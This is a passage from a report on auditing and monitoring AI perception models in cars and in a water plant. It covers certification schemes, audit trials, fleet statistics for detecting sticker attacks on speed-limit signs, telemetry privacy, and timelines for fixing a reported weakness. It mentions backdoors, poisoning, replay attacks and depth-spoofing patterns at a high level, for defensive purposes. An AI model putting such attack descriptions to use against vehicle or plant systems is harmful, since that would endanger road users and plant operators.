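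An acceptance should also expire. The record could limit it to 12 months and to this file hash, and make it valid only while the night-time restriction is active. The acceptance would end early if someone published a projector attack that works in daylight.

### What outsiders can ask to see

Most external checks examine a company's processes. Audi (2025) describes how technical services audit its cybersecurity management system under R155 on behalf of the authorities, with yearly checks between recertifications. A company with a weak model can pass such an audit if its procedures are in order. To assess the model itself, an auditor should pick one threat from the TARA and trace it to the raw trial records.

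Under the new rules for automated driving, an authority can test the claims in a manufacturer's safety case. Draft guidance from spring 2026, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, lets assessors choose test scenarios based on those claims, including scenarios outside the conditions the system is designed for. The manufacturer must explain the root cause of any collision involving the system during testing. UN News reports that test environments, including virtual ones, must meet strict credibility criteria, so an assessor can ask for the comparison between simulated and printed stickers.

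The 2024 paper *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* proposes that an audit cover the model's design, its robustness within the system and the soundness of its defences. It also recommends auditing every production model for known backdoors. It suggests that checking ordinary accuracy is an indirect test for poisoning, but this works only for crude poisoning.

An industrial customer has no legal power to demand documents, but it can require them in the contract. The engineering consultancy Exponent (2025) recommends that supplier agreements include response times for vulnerabilities, so that a car maker doesn't have to negotiate them during an incident.

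A customer might prefer a certificate, but GlobalPlatform's *AI Cybersecurity in Automotive* (2026) argues that full Common Criteria certification, the established scheme for security products, may be difficult for AI systems that change. It favours SESIP, a lighter scheme that can evaluate one component, such as the model package or the software that runs it, in a fixed configuration. This suits a camera unit bought from a supplier, but a retrained model is a new configuration, so the customer should check which hash the certificate covers.

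### What trials of AI audits found

The best-described trial is a joint project by ZF and the BSI, Germany's information security office. It drew up 50 requirements, and Alagarswamy and colleagues tested three of them on a research classifier for German traffic signs. They chose sign recognition from ten driving functions, partly because it was simple and needed few resources.

The classifier failed the worst-case requirement, as described earlier, and passed the other two. For one, the auditors read the documentation and code and found that the training and test data were separate. For the other, they made heat maps of the image regions that had influenced the model, looked at 60 per class, and found that the model relied on the centre of the image. The heat-map test is weak because the pictures in that data set are already cropped around the sign, and a model with a backdoor triggered by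 a yellow square on the sign would probably pass too.

The attack result may also be unreliable. The auditors let the attack change pixels by up to 0.3. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, that is almost ten times the usual 8/255, and a classifier without defences should get nearly every image wrong. This one still got 21% right, so the attack was probably badly tuned, or the 0.3 referred to another scale. The classifier failed anyway, but the same attack could have given a better model a false pass. Auditors need to check the attack program before they use its result.

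According to B2B Cyber Security, the successor project, AIMobilityAudit, was to run until September 2024 and turn the requirements into concrete test criteria. eeNews Europe's *R&D project develops security guidelines for AI applications in cars* describes laboratory attacks on a current sign recognition system. Results from those attacks are hard to find. In January 2025 the BSI submitted *Process Guidelines for Derivation and Practical Evaluation of AI Security Requirements* (2025) to a UN working party, and the guidelines probably grew out of this work.

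Progress since then has been slow. BSI (2023) told a conference that methods and tools for auditing AI either didn't exist or weren't yet practical enough. Its general audit framework, A5, was still a draft in July 2026, open for comment until the end of August (usd AG, *A5*, 2026). The UN group on AI now plans to submit its reference document in June 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A car maker that needs an audit before then will have to agree on the method with its auditor.

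### Monitoring a fleet

After release, the clearest evidence of a sticker on a speed limit sign is that several cars misread the sign while others read it correctly. One car that misreads many signs more likely has a dirty or faulty camera. Other useful evidence includes a reading that jumps from "30" to "80" during an approach, errors that start suddenly at a sign the fleet used to read well, and errors that nearly always make the limit appear higher than it is.

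Fleet totals won't reveal an attack on a single sign. In the earlier example, a million cars each pass 50 signs a day. If the unit dangerously misreads one approach in 100,000 without any attacker, there are 500 such errors a day, and random variation alone changes that total by about 22. If an attacker puts a sticker on one sign that 40 of these cars pass each day, and it works on 11% of approaches, the total rises by about four.

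Four errors in a day at this sign are unusual, because ordinary errors would occur there only about once every seven years. If the company investigates every sign with two dangerous errors in a day, it has a 94% chance of catching this sticker on the first day, and a 60% chance of catching a sticker that works 5% of the time. Random errors would trigger the rule only about once every ten days across the whole fleet. But real errors cluster, because a bent or muddy sign causes errors in many cars, so a person still has to look at pictures.

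An attack on one car on one evening produces one error among 500, which can't be identified statistically. The attacker could project a false sign onto a wall or show it on an electronic billboard, as BSI's *Automated driving as an AI application area* describes. Exponent warns that attacks on cameras and lidar can cause phantom braking or missed obstacles that look just like hardware faults. It recommends keeping the model version and the sensor frames from around each incident, because without them an investigator can't tell an attack from a hardware fault.

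In 2026, two industry associations, OICA and CLEPA, warned that sudden braking is too sensitive a trigger for recording data that heavy vehicles must store for months, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A braking trigger would also miss the sticker attack, which makes the car speed up. It would be better to trigger recording when the car's reading of a sign differs from the map or from other cars' readings of the same sign.

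### What the cars can send home

The amounts below are estimates. A six-second clip at 8 megabits per second takes 6 megabytes. Sending a clip for every sign would take 300 megabytes per car per day, or 300 terabytes per day for the fleet. If the car sends clips only when the sign it detects differs from the map, and this happens at 1% of signs, it sends about 3 megabytes per day. A 100-byte text record for every sign would take 5 kilobytes per car per day.

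The text records cost almost nothing to send, but they raise a greater privacy problem than video, because a list of every sign a car has passed shows where its driver lives and works. Video also shows faces and number plates. In the EU all of this is personal data, so the company needs a legal basis for collecting it and may collect only what the purpose requires.

A reasonable design keeps the readings in the car for a few days and sends only disagreements, with a picture cropped to the sign. If a sign looks suspicious, the server requests any readings of it from other cars. It needs the correct readings too, because four errors in 40 passes suggest a sticker, while four in four may mean that the road authority has put up a new sign. Each car can use a random identifier that changes daily, which is long enough to recognise a faulty camera but too short to follow a driver for a month.

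### Monitoring a plant with no outside connection

The water plant has no fleet to compare itself with. If its detector normally raises one false alarm a week, three or more in a week will happen by chance about every 12 weeks. No outside specialist sees the alarms. If the integrator collects the logs on quarterly visits, an attack recorded in them may already be three months old, so the staff on site need checks they can do themselves.

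The best check is for an operator to read a gauge on the tank, which needs no computer. In the slow attack on the example tank, the level rises 10 centimetres an hour while the falsified sensor reports a constant 2 metres, and the tank overflows after ten hours. An operator who reads the gauge every eight hours will see a difference of at least 20 centimetres from the sensor value before the overflow. If the readings are 12 hours apart, the whole attack could fit between two of them.

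Once a day, a local server can play a recorded incident to a copy of the detector and check that the alarm still sounds. This test would reveal a swapped model file or poisoned retraining. The server can also search for noise that exactly repeats an earlier day's, which is a sign of a replay attack. The maintenance contract should require the integrator to inform the plant of published attacks.

### From a researcher's report to a fix

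Suppose a university group tells a car maker that a sticker made the car read a "30" speed limit sign as "80" on 12 of 30 passes. The security team reproduces the attack on the current version and on every older version still on the road. It then checks whether the attacker stayed within the specification and whether the map check stopped the car from speeding up.

The team also needs to say how serious the weakness is, but the industry has no agreed score for weaknesses in models. CVSS, the usual score for software, varies widely depending on how the team classifies the attack. If the team counts the sticker as a physical attack of high complexity that affects only integrity, version 3.1 gives 4.2 out of 10, or medium. If it counts the sticker as a remote attack of low complexity, because the attacker can be far away when the car passes, the score is 7.5, or high. Neither description fits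 well, and the success rate isn't part of the formula. Until a better score exists, the report should state the success rate on the shipped unit, the attack-potential points, the worst damage, the number of cars and whether another check stops the attack.

The car maker next needs interim measures, because retraining takes too long. It can change a setting so that the driver has to confirm every increase in the speed limit, and ask the road authority to clean any sign where the fleet reports the pattern.

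Meanwhile, the supplier retrains the model with new stickers of this kind and runs the regression tests and the full set of attacks on fresh samples. The car maker repeats its bench and track tests, updates the assurance case and checks whether the change affects the type approval. Exponent describes a conflict between patching quickly and validating safety at this stage. The interim measure eases that conflict because it makes the cars safer while the tests run.

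The car maker then sends the update to 1% of the fleet. Those 10,000 cars should make about 35 dangerous errors a week even without any attack. If the new model doubled that number, the company would notice and stop the rollout. But hardly any of these cars will meet a sticker, so a week with no rise in errors is almost no evidence that the fix works, and the company has to rely on the tests for that.

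These are rough estimates of the time needed:

| Step | Car | Plant detector |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduce and assess | 1 week | 1 week |
| Retrain and test | 7 weeks | 2 weeks |
| Obtain approval or the owner's consent | 2 to 8 weeks | 1 week |
| Roll out | 4 weeks, in stages | 2 weeks beside the old detector |
| Total | 14 to 20 weeks | 6 weeks |

Researchers often publish an attack after 90 days. Most cars don't have the new model by then, so the interim measure has to keep working until they do.

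The plant detector is quicker to replace because it only receives a copy of the readings, so the integrator can install a new one while the plant runs. A fix that moves a sensor to another controller has to wait for a shutdown. If the plant shuts down once a year and the work takes a month to prepare, the wait is between 1 and 13 months, or 7 on average. Until then, the owner relies on gauge readings and the fixed dosing limit.

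It is hard to find a case from 2025 or 2026 in which the maker of a perception or industrial model announced a fix for a published attack. Makers may well respond privately, or include a better model in a routine update without saying why.

In *Illusion of Depth*, Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026) used simple repeating patterns to cause errors in stereo cameras, which estimate distance by comparing two images. On the ZED2, a commercial camera, the patterns made obstacles appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer. In a driving test, half a second of the attack triggered emergency braking in a popular automated driving framework. The weakness comes from how such cameras sample pixels and calibrate their images, and it affects conventional matching programs as well as neural networks, so retraining one model is unlikely to remove it. The researchers found existing defences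 ineffective and proposed a check that detects and suppresses suspicious depth values. A maker who adopted it would have to change the software around the model and test the whole chain again.
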